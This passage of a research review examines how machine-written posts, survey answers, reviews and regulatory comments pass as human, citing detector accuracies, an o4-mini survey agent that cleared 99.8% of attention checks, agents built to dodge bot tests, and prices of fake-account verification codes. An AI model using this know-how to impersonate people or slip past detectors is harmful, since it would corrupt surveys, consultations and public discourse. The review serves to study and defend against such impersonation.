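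Pagan and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off between sounding human and saying what a human would say. The drafts support a weaker claim, that style and meaning vary almost independently. Picking the most human-sounding draft left similarity in meaning about the same as it was without any picking. The trade-off matters more to operators whose accounts have to impersonate a known person or push one particular claim than to those whose accounts only need to blend in, because the latter can use a draft that sounds right but says something else.

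### An older test on five platforms

*MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024) covered more platforms. The researchers took human posts, nearly all from before 2022, from Telegram, Twitter, WhatsApp, the chat service Discord and Gab, a social network known for abusive content. Seven models, the newest from early 2024, paraphrased each post three times. The result was 472,097 texts in 22 languages.

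Five statistical detectors that hadn't trained on these texts did best on Discord, with an average AUC of 0.88, and worst on Gab, with 0.69. They averaged between 0.72 and 0.74 on the other three platforms. Macko and colleagues guess that Gab's vulgar language makes detection difficult. That seems to contradict Pagan and colleagues, who found that toxicity gives machines away, but the tasks were different. A model that paraphrases an insult is given the insult, whereas the models on X and Reddit had to come up with their own.

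Which platforms were hardest for the detectors also changed with the language. The statistical detectors did worst on WhatsApp in English, with an average AUC of 0.69 against 0.76 on Gab, and worst on Twitter in Spanish. Discord was the easiest in both languages. Its messages were the shortest, with a median of nine words, so the ten extra tokens the researchers allowed in a paraphrase could double a message's length. That added length is a clue that has little to do with how well the model writes.

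Training detectors on the platform where they were tested nearly removed the differences between platforms. Detectors trained on all five platforms had an average AUC of 0.93 on Gab and 0.98 on Discord. Those trained only on Discord still scored 0.98 there but 0.82 on Twitter. So part of the reason a platform seems difficult is that the detector was trained on a different one.

Jiang, Schwab and Li (*SPADE*, 2026) found something similar with a newer detector, which they tested on texts by seven older assistants in eight genres. The detector's AUC ranged only from 0.90 for news to 0.98 for scientific abstracts, with Reddit posts near the top of that range. On the same texts, the AUC of Binoculars ranged from 0.54 for recipes to 0.81 for abstracts.

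### Why was X the easiest place to pass?

Pagan and colleagues suggest that models may imitate X well because of its distinctive style or because they were trained on so many posts from it, but the researchers tested neither idea. The shortness of posts could also explain the close imitation, since a short text gives any judge less evidence.

Shortness alone doesn't explain the results. Bluesky posts are about as short as those on X, yet the classifier recognised machine replies more easily on Bluesky, even with only about a quarter as many replies to learn from. On Discord, the shortest messages were the easiest to judge.

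Length may have helped the models pass as human on X in another way. They wrote one sentence on every platform, which is normal for a reply on X but short for a Reddit argument. Word count was a leading signal of machine text on Bluesky and Reddit but not on X. Some of the models' advantage on X therefore probably comes from a length instruction that happened to suit the platform, and an experiment that matched the usual comment length on each platform might find a smaller gap.

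Hashtags and emojis gave machines away on X at first, so the site's unusual style did not help them pass as human. But these conventions are easy to notice and copy, and the machines were no longer at a disadvantage once they had examples. A setting whose quirks are all obvious may be easier to imitate than one with plain language and habits that are hard to describe.

The amount of training data could reasonably explain X's advantage, but nobody has tested this. It would account for the success of base models, which reproduce what they have read, and for the poorer results on Bluesky, which is much newer than X. It fits Reddit less well, because language models have also read a great deal of Reddit. It also fits MultiSocial less well, since Twitter was in the middle of the five platforms there, although paraphrasing may require less knowledge of a platform than writing a reply from scratch.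 The Georgetown readers found machine posts harder to recognise on X than on TikTok, so the advantage isn't limited to classifiers, but this result doesn't explain its source.

In Pagan and colleagues' study, one collection of posts represents each of the three platforms. All the Reddit replies came from r/politics. The Bluesky posts came from *BluePrint* (Bück-Kaeffer, Chooi and colleagues, 2025), which gathered them around the Canadian election of 2025 and, to protect privacy, grouped similar accounts together and replaced usernames with a placeholder. A model imitating a Bluesky "user" was therefore imitating a group of accounts, and any placeholders left in the human replies would have given the classifier an easy clue. A knitting subreddit might rank quite differently from r/politics.

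### Assistant training and the register of a community

Base models write more like people than assistants do because companies train assistants on examples of helpful, polished and well-structured answers, and on raters' preferences between answers. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and assistant versions of the same models by giving them identical human-written openings from abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, college essays and news. The study kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original. Of the two AI detectors used, Pangram flagged 9.2% of the base models' texts and 98.5% of the assistants', while GPTZero flagged 2.9% and 84.5%.

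With the subject, length and model family held constant, the further training must account for most of that gap. But the 9.2% doesn't mean that base models write like people. Commercial detectors are presumably trained mainly on text from assistants, since those are what the public uses, and may never have been trained on text from a base model. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), a detector trained on eight versions of a model, including the base version, was right 97.3% of the time for the base version and 100% for some of the others. Pagan and colleagues' classifiers, also trained on the models they judged, were right about base models at least 75% of the time in most cases. A base model's large advantage therefore shrinks considerably when the detector has been trained on base models.

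An assistant is easier to spot where people's usual way of writing is further from polite, helpful prose. Suppose half the comments under football videos come from machines, 30% of people's comments contain an insult, and the assistant never writes one. A judge who called every insulting comment human and every other comment machine-made would be right 65% of the time. On a professional network where 2% of people's posts are insulting, the same rule would be right 51% of the time. The same goes for teasing, in-jokes and sarcasm, whose absence Bouleimen and colleagues' more successful judges mentioned, among other things.

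*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto et al., 2025) compared formal and informal writing. Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, imitated 400 people who had written news articles, work emails, Reddit posts or blogs. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of what to say. Software that checks authorship then compared each imitation with the person's own text. It accepted 95% to 97% of the news articles and 96% to 97% of the emails as the same person's work, but only 50% to 66% of the Reddit posts and 17% to 21% of the blog posts.

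The news result is weaker evidence of imitation than it looks, because the software also accepted about 93% of the articles when the models were given no samples. It was probably recognising each journalist's usual subjects. The emails are better evidence, because samples raised acceptance from about 85% to 96%. GPTZero was also most likely to label emails human. It did so for 54% of Gemini's emails, but only about 20% of Gemini's texts in each of the other genres.

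Formal settings hide assistants better from readers than from software. Most of the texts that Anand and colleagues used were formal, and Pangram still recognised nearly all of the assistants' work. Assistants have habits that readers are unlikely to object to in a report or a LinkedIn post but that a detector can count. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) lists several that earlier research had found, including using more nouns made from verbs, such as "operation" from "operate", and expressing uncertainty less often. GPT-4o used some words, such as "tapestry" and "camaraderie", more than 100 times as often as people do.

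### How large are the effects?

The table compares how much results changed when researchers varied the model, its preparation or the setting. Each number is the gap between the lowest and highest result, in percentage points, with AUC multiplied by 100. A range means the gap varied, for example by genre.

| Study and judge | Changing the model | Changing the preparation | Changing the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
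| Pagan and colleagues, trained classifier | About 10 or less between base models | About 10, at most 20 | About 10 or less for base models |
| Macko and colleagues, Fast-DetectGPT | 27 | Not tested | 9 |
| Macko and colleagues, DetectLLM-LRR | 15 | Not tested | 25 |
| Wang and colleagues, authorship software | 1–16 | 2–13 | 76–81 |
| Wang and colleagues, GPTZero | 18–40 | 0–52 | 14–36 |
| Anand and colleagues, Pangram | 89 between base models and assistants | Not tested | Not reported |

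The model figures for Macko and colleagues leave out Gemini, whose texts averaged 71 words, while the human posts averaged 13. DetectLLM-LRR is another statistical detector.

Whether the model or the platform matters more depends on the detector, even when the texts are the same. For Fast-DetectGPT, the choice of model mattered three times as much as the platform, while for DetectLLM-LRR the platform mattered more. Discord accounts for most of the platform effect. Without it, the gap between platforms shrinks to 7 points for Fast-DetectGPT and 6 for DetectLLM-LRR, and the model matters more for both. Each gap also depends on which models and platforms the researchers included, so results from five similar platforms and seven very different models will tend to show that the model matters more.

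The two largest gaps are the 89 points between base models and assistants and the 76 to 81 points between formal writing and personal blogs, though the authorship software inflates the second by recognising subject matter. Both reflect the difference between an assistant's polished prose and the way people write in a particular place. Changing the model can narrow that difference, and so can moving to a more formal setting.

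Differences between one assistant and another are smaller, but they aren't negligible. GPTZero labelled as human 31% of the news articles written by Gemma 3, a Google model, and almost none of those written by GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPTZero is better tuned to OpenAI's models, which would explain part of the gap.

### When people write more like machines

The gap between human and machine writing can also shrink because people change how they write. Since ChatGPT's release, human writing has moved towards the style of language models, at least where people have reasons to use one. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compares more than 37,000 papers on language technology from the two years before the release and the two years after it. It also compares 3,000 passages with versions that a language model had improved, which tended to have longer words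 and a less varied vocabulary. The later papers differ from the earlier ones in broadly the same ways as the improved passages differ from the originals.

Models also make different people's writing more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which essays by different authors became less diverse when they wrote with an assistant, and an analysis of 880,000 texts which found that models kept the core content but made the style more uniform. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models asked to edit people's essays changed the argument as well as the style, and roughly doubled both the positive and the negative sentiment. It also cites evidence that people are picking up the models' phrasing even when they speak.

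When people post a model's text as their own, fake accounts become harder to detect. If a share *s* of human posts comes from the same model as the machine accounts' posts, the TV between the two groups falls to (1 − *s*) times its former value. Suppose the TV was 0.7, which allows a best possible accuracy of 85%. If 30% of human posts are the model's text, the TV falls to 0.49 and the best possible accuracy to about 75%. This drop, with no change to the model, is about as large as the one Pagan and colleagues achieved by carefully preparing the model.

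The effect will vary widely between sites. If people posted all the text that detectors flag, *s* would be about 4% on Reddit and 42% on LinkedIn. Starting from the same TV of 0.7, the best possible accuracy would fall to about 84% on Reddit and 70% on LinkedIn. The studies of changing style mostly cover academic papers and essays, so they don't show whether people who never use an assistant have begun to write like one in casual posts. If they have, the effect is probably much smaller than that of pasting.

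### Which findings might newer models overturn?

The accuracy figures are the results most likely to be out of date. Pagan and colleagues used open models from 2025 or earlier, nearly all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the models in MultiSocial are older still. In Ibrahim and Zaki's tests, Fast-DetectGPT did much worse on newer models than on GPT-4o, which suggests that 70% to 80% accuracy is now optimistic for a detector that hasn't been trained on output from the model it is testing.

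The finding that size doesn't help is also weak, because it rests mainly on one 70-billion-parameter model writing single sentences. Trokhymovych and colleagues found the opposite for the detector Fast-DetectGPT, which did worse on text from a 235-billion-parameter model than from an 8-billion one, though the two models came from different companies. The strongest models of late 2026 differ from small ones in much more than size, and they may benefit more from a persona, as GPT-4.5 did.

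X ranked at the bottom for all nine models, however they were prepared, so its position probably doesn't depend on any one model. The ranking could still change if newer models have learned more from Reddit or Bluesky, or if researchers stop asking for a single sentence on every platform.

The gap between base models and assistants is the finding most likely to last, because it has a clear cause and Anand and colleagues found it again in 2026. It may matter less in practice, though, since companies usually offer their strongest models only as assistants. Base models may also be losing their advantage. According to *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), nobody can rule out that newer ones, such as Llama and Mistral, were trained partly on the output of other language models. A base model trained on a web full of assistants' prose will continue some texts in an assistant's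 voice.

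## What happens in surveys, reviews and public consultations, where nobody replies?

In online surveys, restaurant reviews and comments on proposed regulations, a stranger generally sends one short text on a subject somebody else has chosen, and nobody writes back. Each of these traits removes evidence that someone trying to spot a machine on Reddit or X might have.

When each author submits only once, a judge can't average over many posts, which is what turned weak detectors into good ones on the fox8 botnet. A fixed topic gives the machine something to say. It also means people tend to make the same few points in the same phrases, so each word is weaker evidence of whether a person wrote it. Readers don't know how a stranger usually writes or whether the stranger's story is true. One comment that software sent to a US health agency in 2019 described 35 years as a social worker. In a conversation,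 a real social worker could have asked about the job, as the rock climbers did about fear, but a comment form doesn't let readers ask questions.

People who collect submissions have an advantage over someone scrolling through a feed because they receive every entry and can compare them. Survey researchers also write the questions and control the web page, so they can record how an answer arrived as well as its wording.

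### An automated survey respondent

Online surveys pay people small sums to answer questions, and researchers have long worried that some participants click without reading. They usually guard against this with attention checks, such as an instruction to tick a particular box. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed that these checks do little against a language model.

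His program gave OpenAI's o4-mini a persona with an age, income, education and home state, plus a memory of its earlier answers. It entered its answers at a human pace. In 6,000 attempts at 20 different attention checks, it made 10 mistakes, a pass rate of 99.8%. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a model and hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution.

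Each response was plausible, but a whole sample of them would have looked odd. On a questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking, the program's answers agreed almost perfectly with one another, with an internal consistency of 0.99 out of 1. On another, about the wish for chaos, it never endorsed two of the items. It got 75% of the state capitals right, which Westwood considers too many for a typical person. A researcher could spot these patterns in 300 such responses, but probably not if only 20 were mixed in with 1,500 real ones.

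Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, each with about 1,600 respondents, and calculated that between 10 and 52 false responses would have changed which candidate led. A one-point lead among 1,600 people is 16 people, so 17 extra answers for the other candidate would reverse it.

### The industry's reply and two audits

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood showed only that software can finish a survey once a person hands it the link. They distinguish this from people pasting in a chatbot's answers, and from agents that maintain a survey panel account without human help. Companies such as Prolific, which recruits survey participants, store each person's identity, device data and past behaviour, so they know respondents who are strangers to the researcher. Westwood's program never had to build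 up such a history. The objection is sound, although one of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. It leaves open how many machines get through in practice.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, paid for by Prolific, of how many online survey responses come from AI. Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey firms, and about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). In an earlier trial, the tool had caught all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood declined to join the study, citing Prolific's financial stake and outsiders' inability to examine the tool. The low flag rate shows that the tool rarely flags human responses by mistake. How reliably it catches AI responses is less certain,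 because the trial covered only five AI systems, one of which Prolific had built.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, published a more open audit in October 2026. They tried 12 tests on 211 people who took a survey in person and on several AI agents. Five tests separated the two groups well:

- the pattern of typing;
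- a multi-part task that is easy for a model and hard for a person;
- two instructions in transparent text, which software reads and people don't see;
- reCAPTCHA, Google's check for automated visitors.

Zhang and colleagues flagged any response that failed at least one of the five tests. None of the five was an ordinary attention check, which fits Westwood's result. This rule flagged every commercial agent running on simple instructions and 2.4% of the people. On the seven online platforms, the share of responses flagged ranged from 6% at Prolific, which is not statistically different from the in-person group, to 41% at MTurk.

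Outside experts then built agents to escape detection. All six agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey failed. One designer knew every test and could practise on the survey, and that agent passed the four tests it tried to pass. It took 22.5 minutes, against 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a fee of $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could earn money this way, but someone who wants to move a poll doesn't need to make a profit. At $6.23 each, the 52 responses in Westwood's worst case would cost about $324. The bigger obstacles would be learning the tests in advance and getting 52 accounts into the sample.

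A survey participant who is falsely accused loses the fee, and possibly future work. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recruited only people with an approval rate above 98% and paid everyone, including those they suspected. If every researcher instead rejected anyone who failed the five tests, and the 2.4% of errors were spread evenly, an honest person's approval rate would drop to 97.6%, just below that threshold. More likely, the errors would fall repeatedly on people who type or browse in unusual ways, who would lose far more.

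### How much crowd work do machines already write?

The earliest estimate, from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used a language model to summarise texts. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) put the share at around 30% for a similar task on Prolific. Asking people not to use a model, and making it harder to do so, cut that share by about half.

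In mid-2025, two teams recorded how people entered their answers. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants with the text they submitted. Xu and Malkin looked for participants who copied survey questions and pasted text from elsewhere, and counted anyone who admitted using AI.

| Date | Platform | Share | What the researchers counted |
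|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | MTurk | 33–46% | Summaries written with a model |
| 2023 | Prolific | About 30% | Summaries written with a model |
| May–July 2025 | Prolific | About 9% | Answers the person can't have typed |
| July–August 2025 | Prolific | 8% | Suspicious copying and pasting, or admitted AI use |
| July–August 2025 | MTurk | 84% | Suspicious copying and pasting, or admitted AI use |
| 2026 | MTurk | About 16% | Likely AI agents, by Prolific's tool |
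| 2026 | Prolific | 6% | Failures on any of five AI tests |
| 2026 | MTurk | 41% | Failures on any of five AI tests |

The drop from 30% to 9% on Prolific doesn't mean that people there use AI less, because the tasks differed. Summarising scientific abstracts is tedious and takes a model seconds, while a survey may ask for only a sentence or two. The MTurk figures differ partly because the 84% includes people who pasted in a model's answers, while the 2026 audits were looking for software that completes the whole survey. Even the 41% may include some pasting, since nearly all of those participants failed the typing test. The samples were also small, with 49 people for the 84% figure and 100 for the 41%. MTurk is much worse than Prolific by all three figures. Amazon stopped accepting new MTurk customers at the end of July 2026.

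Looser measures, such as counting any copying or pasting, overstate LLM use. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Xu and Malkin found at least one copy or paste event in 31% of their responses and considered such events too common to be much evidence of LLM use.

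The suspected AI answers in Xu and Malkin's study were longer than the others, with a median of 31 words against 12, and more alike. When the survey asked whom people would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users chose a scientist, most often Alan Turing, compared with 1 of the other 153. A fixed topic therefore helps a judge who can compare all the answers, because six answers of "Alan Turing" in one survey are suspicious even though one alone is not.

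Careless answers are weaker evidence of a machine. Only 67% of the suspected AI users passed a simple reading question that 91% of the others passed, although current chatbots answer it correctly. Xu and Malkin attribute this to people letting a model write the open answers and clicking through the rest themselves. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on MTurk, fewer people seemed to use AI, but 29% of responses were junk, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policies. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a worldwide trade in survey-taking, in which many apparent bots are people with poor English who want the fee.

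No panel company screens the people who answer an open-link survey. In September 2025, researchers posted a podiatry survey on professional and social networks and expected about 60 responses, according to *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research*. They had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334 responses, and the team suspected that AI had written most of them. The size of the jump made the problem easy to notice, and a tenth as many responses spread over a month might have gone unnoticed.

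### Restaurant reviews

For *The Turing test of online reviews*, Kovács (2024) collected real Yelp reviews from 2019 and had GPT-4 write a counterpart to each, about the same restaurant and at about the same length. He then showed each reader 20 reviews. Readers saw only the text, without the reviewer's profile or other reviews, and told human from machine correctly about half the time. According to AAU's *AI Can Write a More Believable Restaurant Review Than a Human Can*, 6 of the 151 readers earned the bonus he had promised for classifying at least 16 correctly. Guessing alone would have produced about one winner, so a few readers probably did notice something.

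In a second experiment, GPT-4 wrote the reviews from scratch, and readers did worse. According to Such Science's *AI-Generated Reviews Fool Humans and Detectors, Threatening Trust in Online Platforms*, they took 64% of the machine reviews for human but recognised only about half of the real ones. With equal numbers of each, they would have been right about 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They were noticing a real difference but misinterpreting it, as were the judges who took GPT-4.5 for the human in live conversation.

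Software did no better. Kovács ran 102 reviews through Copyleaks, a commercial detector, which labelled them all human. When he asked GPT-4 itself how likely each review was to be AI-generated, it rated most of them, both human and machine-written, 10 to 20 out of 100. Detectors have improved since these 2024 results, but a review of a few dozen words is still very short for a general-purpose detector.

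In The Star's *The chef is human. The reviewer isn't* (2024), Kovács recalls that GPT-4's first imitations of Yelp reviews fooled few people. They ran long, and readers recognised the real reviews by their typos and capital letters. GPT-4's reviews passed as human only after he rewrote its instructions to cover these habits.

Detectors trained on reviews should do better than general-purpose ones. *Combat AI With AI* (2023) trained one on GPT imitations of reviews by Yelp's most trusted members, and it clearly beat existing tools on that kind of text. The researchers then used it to flag likely fakes among other Yelp reviews, but they couldn't check the flags because nobody knew which of those reviews a machine had written. Stony Brook University's *Can you tell which of these two reviews was written* describes a comparison of human and ChatGPT reviews of 20 Chicago hotels on 13 traits, including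 age, openness and empathy. ChatGPT seemed to have trouble with the range of human emotion and personality. This weakness may help detect a chatbot with basic instructions, but Kovács's pilot suggests that better instructions can quickly remove a difference.

For review sites, whether a review is true matters more than whether a machine wrote it. People can write false reviews without any software, and a genuine customer may use a chatbot to tidy up a complaint. If a site deletes that complaint, it loses a true report and distorts the restaurant's rating. But the customer loses little beyond the effort of writing, so false accusations do less harm than in surveys, and a site can filter more aggressively. False reviews do influence people. In an experiment with 302 participants, *Authentic or Fabricated* found that human reviews, polished machine reviews and machine reviews with human-like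 errors all increased people's wish to visit a restaurant.

### Comments on proposed regulations

US agencies must invite public comments on proposed rules and consider the relevant ones. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all websites alike. Campaigns had produced most of them by copying text or swapping synonyms. Only 6% were unique, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, and seven texts made up 38%. Comparing the comments exposed the campaigns, though reading a single comment might not have.

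Language models can make every comment different. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes a test of this by Weiss in October 2019, on a real consultation about Idaho's plan to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Weiss took the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and trained it further on 18,896 comments about similar plans in other states. Over four days his program submitted 1,001 comments, more than half of the 1,810 the agency received. The website accepted 897 from a single laptop before it blocked one. Weiss withdrew them all when the consultation closed.

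He then asked people on MTurk to classify a sample of the comments. To qualify, they had to sort at least five of six easy examples correctly, and 90 of the 198 people who finished did not. The remaining 108 were right 49.6% of the time. They classified 69% of the machine comments and 67% of the human ones as human.

Many of the human comments that readers mistook for bot comments were only a few words long or contained misspellings, stray brackets or capital letters. Fewer than half of readers judged that a human had written "WORK REQUIREMENTS ARE ILLEGAL." An agency that discarded whatever looked automated would therefore tend to exclude people who write little or with difficulty. It would also take a legal risk, because courts had already blocked Medicaid decisions in three states where officials had not properly considered the comments.

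Weiss recommended CAPTCHAs, or a code sent to the commenter's phone or email. He acknowledged that CAPTCHAs are hard for some people with disabilities, and that requiring contact details would end anonymous comments. According to *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, however, the FCC had held that the content of a comment mattered and the signature didn't. That makes sense for judging a legal argument, which is as good from a machine as from a lawyer, but not for counting how many people object, since a machine can submit any number of objections.

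In June 2025, Southern California's air quality regulator voted 7 to 5 to reject rules to phase out gas appliances, after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them. The number of comments seems to have influenced the vote. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that most items on the regulator's agenda attract fewer than ten. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reprinted by Government Technology, traced the comments to CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns.

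The evidence that the comments were forged is weaker than some accounts imply. Staff judged them suspicious from their language and metadata and wrote to about 175 of the senders. Five answered, and three said they had sent nothing, as Planning Magazine reports. That is a majority of respondents, as an opinion piece on ArcaMax says, but three out of five is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and the 170 who didn't answer may differ from the five who did. The regulator never established that AI wrote the comments. Lawmakers have asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), and the regulator is considering a check that commenters are human.

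### Letters to state legislators

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University trained GPT-3 on students' letters about six issues, including gun control and taxes. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators. They measured how often the offices replied, reasoning that a busy office wouldn't answer an obviously machine-written email. Overall, GPT-3's emails drew replies about two percentage points less often. Reply rates were virtually the same on gun control and health, but differed by about four points on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

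A reply is weak evidence that an office believed a person wrote the letter. The office may answer a letter it finds odd, because ignoring a real voter is worse than writing to a machine. The importance of a two-point gap in reply rates also depends on how often offices reply. If they answer 20% of human-written letters, machine-written letters get one-tenth fewer replies, and if they answer 80%, one-fortieth fewer.

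Legislators can write back, unlike agencies that collect comments through a form, and some did. GPT-3 wrote one letter as "Rebecca Johnson", a single father. A legislator replied that this was confusing and asked whether Rebecca was really the writer's name, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. Such mistakes are a weakness of the model, and newer models make fewer of them. Kreps and Kriner suggest looking for a lack of local detail, and relying more on town meetings and polls. Meetings are safer than polls, because a few false responses can tip a close poll.

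### Did weak models pass because of the setting?

GPT-2 and GPT-3 were weak by today's standards, so the setting may explain part of their results. The amount of help the model had also varied between experiments and made a large difference.

| Experiment | Model | Help the model received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid comments, 2019 | Smallest GPT-2 | Training on earlier comments; a person discarded half the drafts | Passed as human as often as real comments |
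| Letters to legislators, 2020 | GPT-3 | Training on students' letters | Two points fewer replies |
| Restaurant reviews, pilot | GPT-4 | Simple instructions | Fooled few readers |
| Restaurant reviews, main tests | GPT-4 | Detailed instructions on length and style | Passed as often as real reviews, or more often |

Weiss read 2,082 drafts and kept the 1,001 that were coherent and relevant. If he had used all the drafts and readers had recognised 90% of the ones he discarded, they would have caught about 62% of the machine comments instead of 31%, and their accuracy would have been about 64%. The GPT-4 pilot is stronger evidence that the setting isn't the whole explanation, because a far better model failed in a one-off setting until someone taught it the register.

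Other evidence does suggest that the setting matters. In live chat, GPT-4 passed as human less often than real people did, even with its best instructions, but its reviews passed more often than real ones. The judges and tasks were different, but those differences alone probably don't explain why the gap reversed. The most likely explanation is that a single short text on a set topic is easy to imitate once the model has learned, through training or instructions, how people write in that setting. No experiment has tested the same models, with the same help, in both a one-off setting and a conversation, so we don't know how much of the effect comes from the setting.

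Surveys differ from reviews and public consultations because the text of an answer is no longer the main evidence of whether a person wrote it. Westwood's program wrote convincing answers. Commercial agents do too, but Zhang and colleagues caught them by how they typed and by checking whether they followed text that people can't see. Comment forms and review boxes could record some of the same signals, but the Medicaid website in 2019 apparently used little beyond the sender's address. Better models have also removed most of the labour of producing fake responses. Weiss had to read two drafts for every comment he sent, while Westwood wrote a single prompt of about 500 words that covered all personas and questions.

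## Which platform features make impersonation easier or harder?

A platform has little control over how well a model writes, but it decides how much money or effort an account requires, how much of the account's history other users can see, and what its owner has to prove. Bot operators can get around almost any of these measures with enough money or effort, so a measure's value depends on whether it burdens them more than ordinary people.

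### Signals that are hard to fake

Donath, in *Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community*, asked how people on Usenet, a network of discussion groups popular in the 1990s, could know who they were talking to. She borrowed a theory from biology that distinguishes assessment signals, which are hard to produce without the trait they advertise, from conventional signals, which are linked to the trait only by custom. Big antlers are an assessment signal of a stag's strength because it must be strong to carry them. A "Powerlifter" T-shirt is a conventional signal. Anyone can wear one, and if enough weak people do, it stops being evidence of strength.

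Fluent, relevant writing used to be close to an assessment signal of being human, because machines couldn't produce it. Language models have made it a conventional signal. Donath now writes on her website that artificial agents mimic human signals of trustworthiness to win people's confidence.

The theory also covers the downsides of checking. Challenging the man in the T-shirt to a fight would reveal whether he is strong, but the challenger could get hurt if he is. Asking strangers to prove they are human has a similar problem, because it offends only those who really are.

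A sign of being human protects a setting only if it costs a machine operator more than it costs a person. Cost per post is the fairest comparison, because a person can use one account for years while an operator keeps losing accounts and replacing them. If an account costs *c* and lasts for *n* posts, each post costs *c*/*n*. A platform can raise the operator's cost per post by making accounts more expensive or by removing machine-run accounts sooner.

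### The price of an account

Most platforms send new users a code by text message. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes a thriving market in these codes and tracks their daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The average price of a code was 8 cents for Facebook, 10 cents for X and Instagram, and 11 cents for TikTok and LinkedIn, according to The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025).

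The price of the phone verification codes needed to register fake accounts depends heavily on the country. The University of Cambridge, whose researchers run the price index, reports that codes are almost as cheap in the US and the UK as in Russia. In the year to July 2025 they averaged 26 cents in the US and 10 cents in the UK, but $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards cost more and photo ID rules apply. An operator who wants to deceive Japanese readers on X can still register with a Russian number, because X doesn't display phone numbers. WhatsApp and Telegram do display them, and their codes cost more, presumably because a foreign number would look suspicious. However, displaying numbers also lets strangers call users who don't want to be called.

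Operators pay less per account when a platform lets them register several accounts with one phone number. *Identity Amortization* (2026) calculates the savings from older published prices: 14 cents for a single verification code, 14 to 42 cents for a SIM card, and about half a cent for an email account and a solved puzzle. A person who needs one account pays 14.6 cents, while an operator who registers five accounts with each SIM card pays 3 to 9 cents per account. The comparison is a little unfair to phone checks, because most people already own a phone and pay nothing extra. The savings disappear if the platform allows only one account per number.

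Operators can also buy existing accounts. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found 38,000 accounts for sale, with median prices of $298 on Instagram and $755 on TikTok. Those prices probably pay for followers as well. The table shows three of these prices divided by the number of posts an account makes.

| Price of the account | Operator who loses it after 2 posts | Operator who loses it after 100 posts | Person who posts 1,000 times |
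|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (average code for X) | 5 cents | 0.1 cents | 0.01 cents |
| $4.93 (average code in Japan) | $2.47 | 5 cents | 0.5 cents |
| $298 (existing Instagram account) | $149 | $2.98 | 30 cents |

When accounts cost ten cents each, an operator can afford to lose them even if the platform removes them very quickly. The operator can post only once per account, so that detectors cannot average over several posts, and 100 posts still cost only $10. At the Japanese price of $4.93 per account, the same 100 posts would cost $493, which would make most advertising spam unprofitable but would not stop a well-funded political campaign.

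A platform could set this price itself by charging a sign-up fee. A one-time $5 fee would have roughly the same effect as Japan's rules, no matter where the operator buys phone numbers. No platform in these studies has tested such a fee, and it would have drawbacks for honest people. Paying usually links an account to a name, some people have no card, and many who would have written one useful comment would leave.

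### Age, reputation and a visible past

Many communities refuse posts from accounts that are too new or have too little karma, Reddit's name for points from other users' votes. A minimum age is a weak defence because operators can buy old accounts or wait for new ones to age. About 30% of the accounts in the sales study dated from before 2020, and registering 1,000 accounts and keeping them for a year costs little more than the codes.

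Reputation is harder to get because other people have to grant it, but an operator with many accounts can have them upvote each other. Reddit revokes nearly two million inauthentic votes a day, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21*.

Both requirements keep out honest newcomers, including people who open a new account to ask about an illness or a violent partner. A new site can hardly use them, since nobody there has an old account. PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human* reports that Digg, a competitor of Reddit, shut down in March 2026 after it failed to contain its bots.

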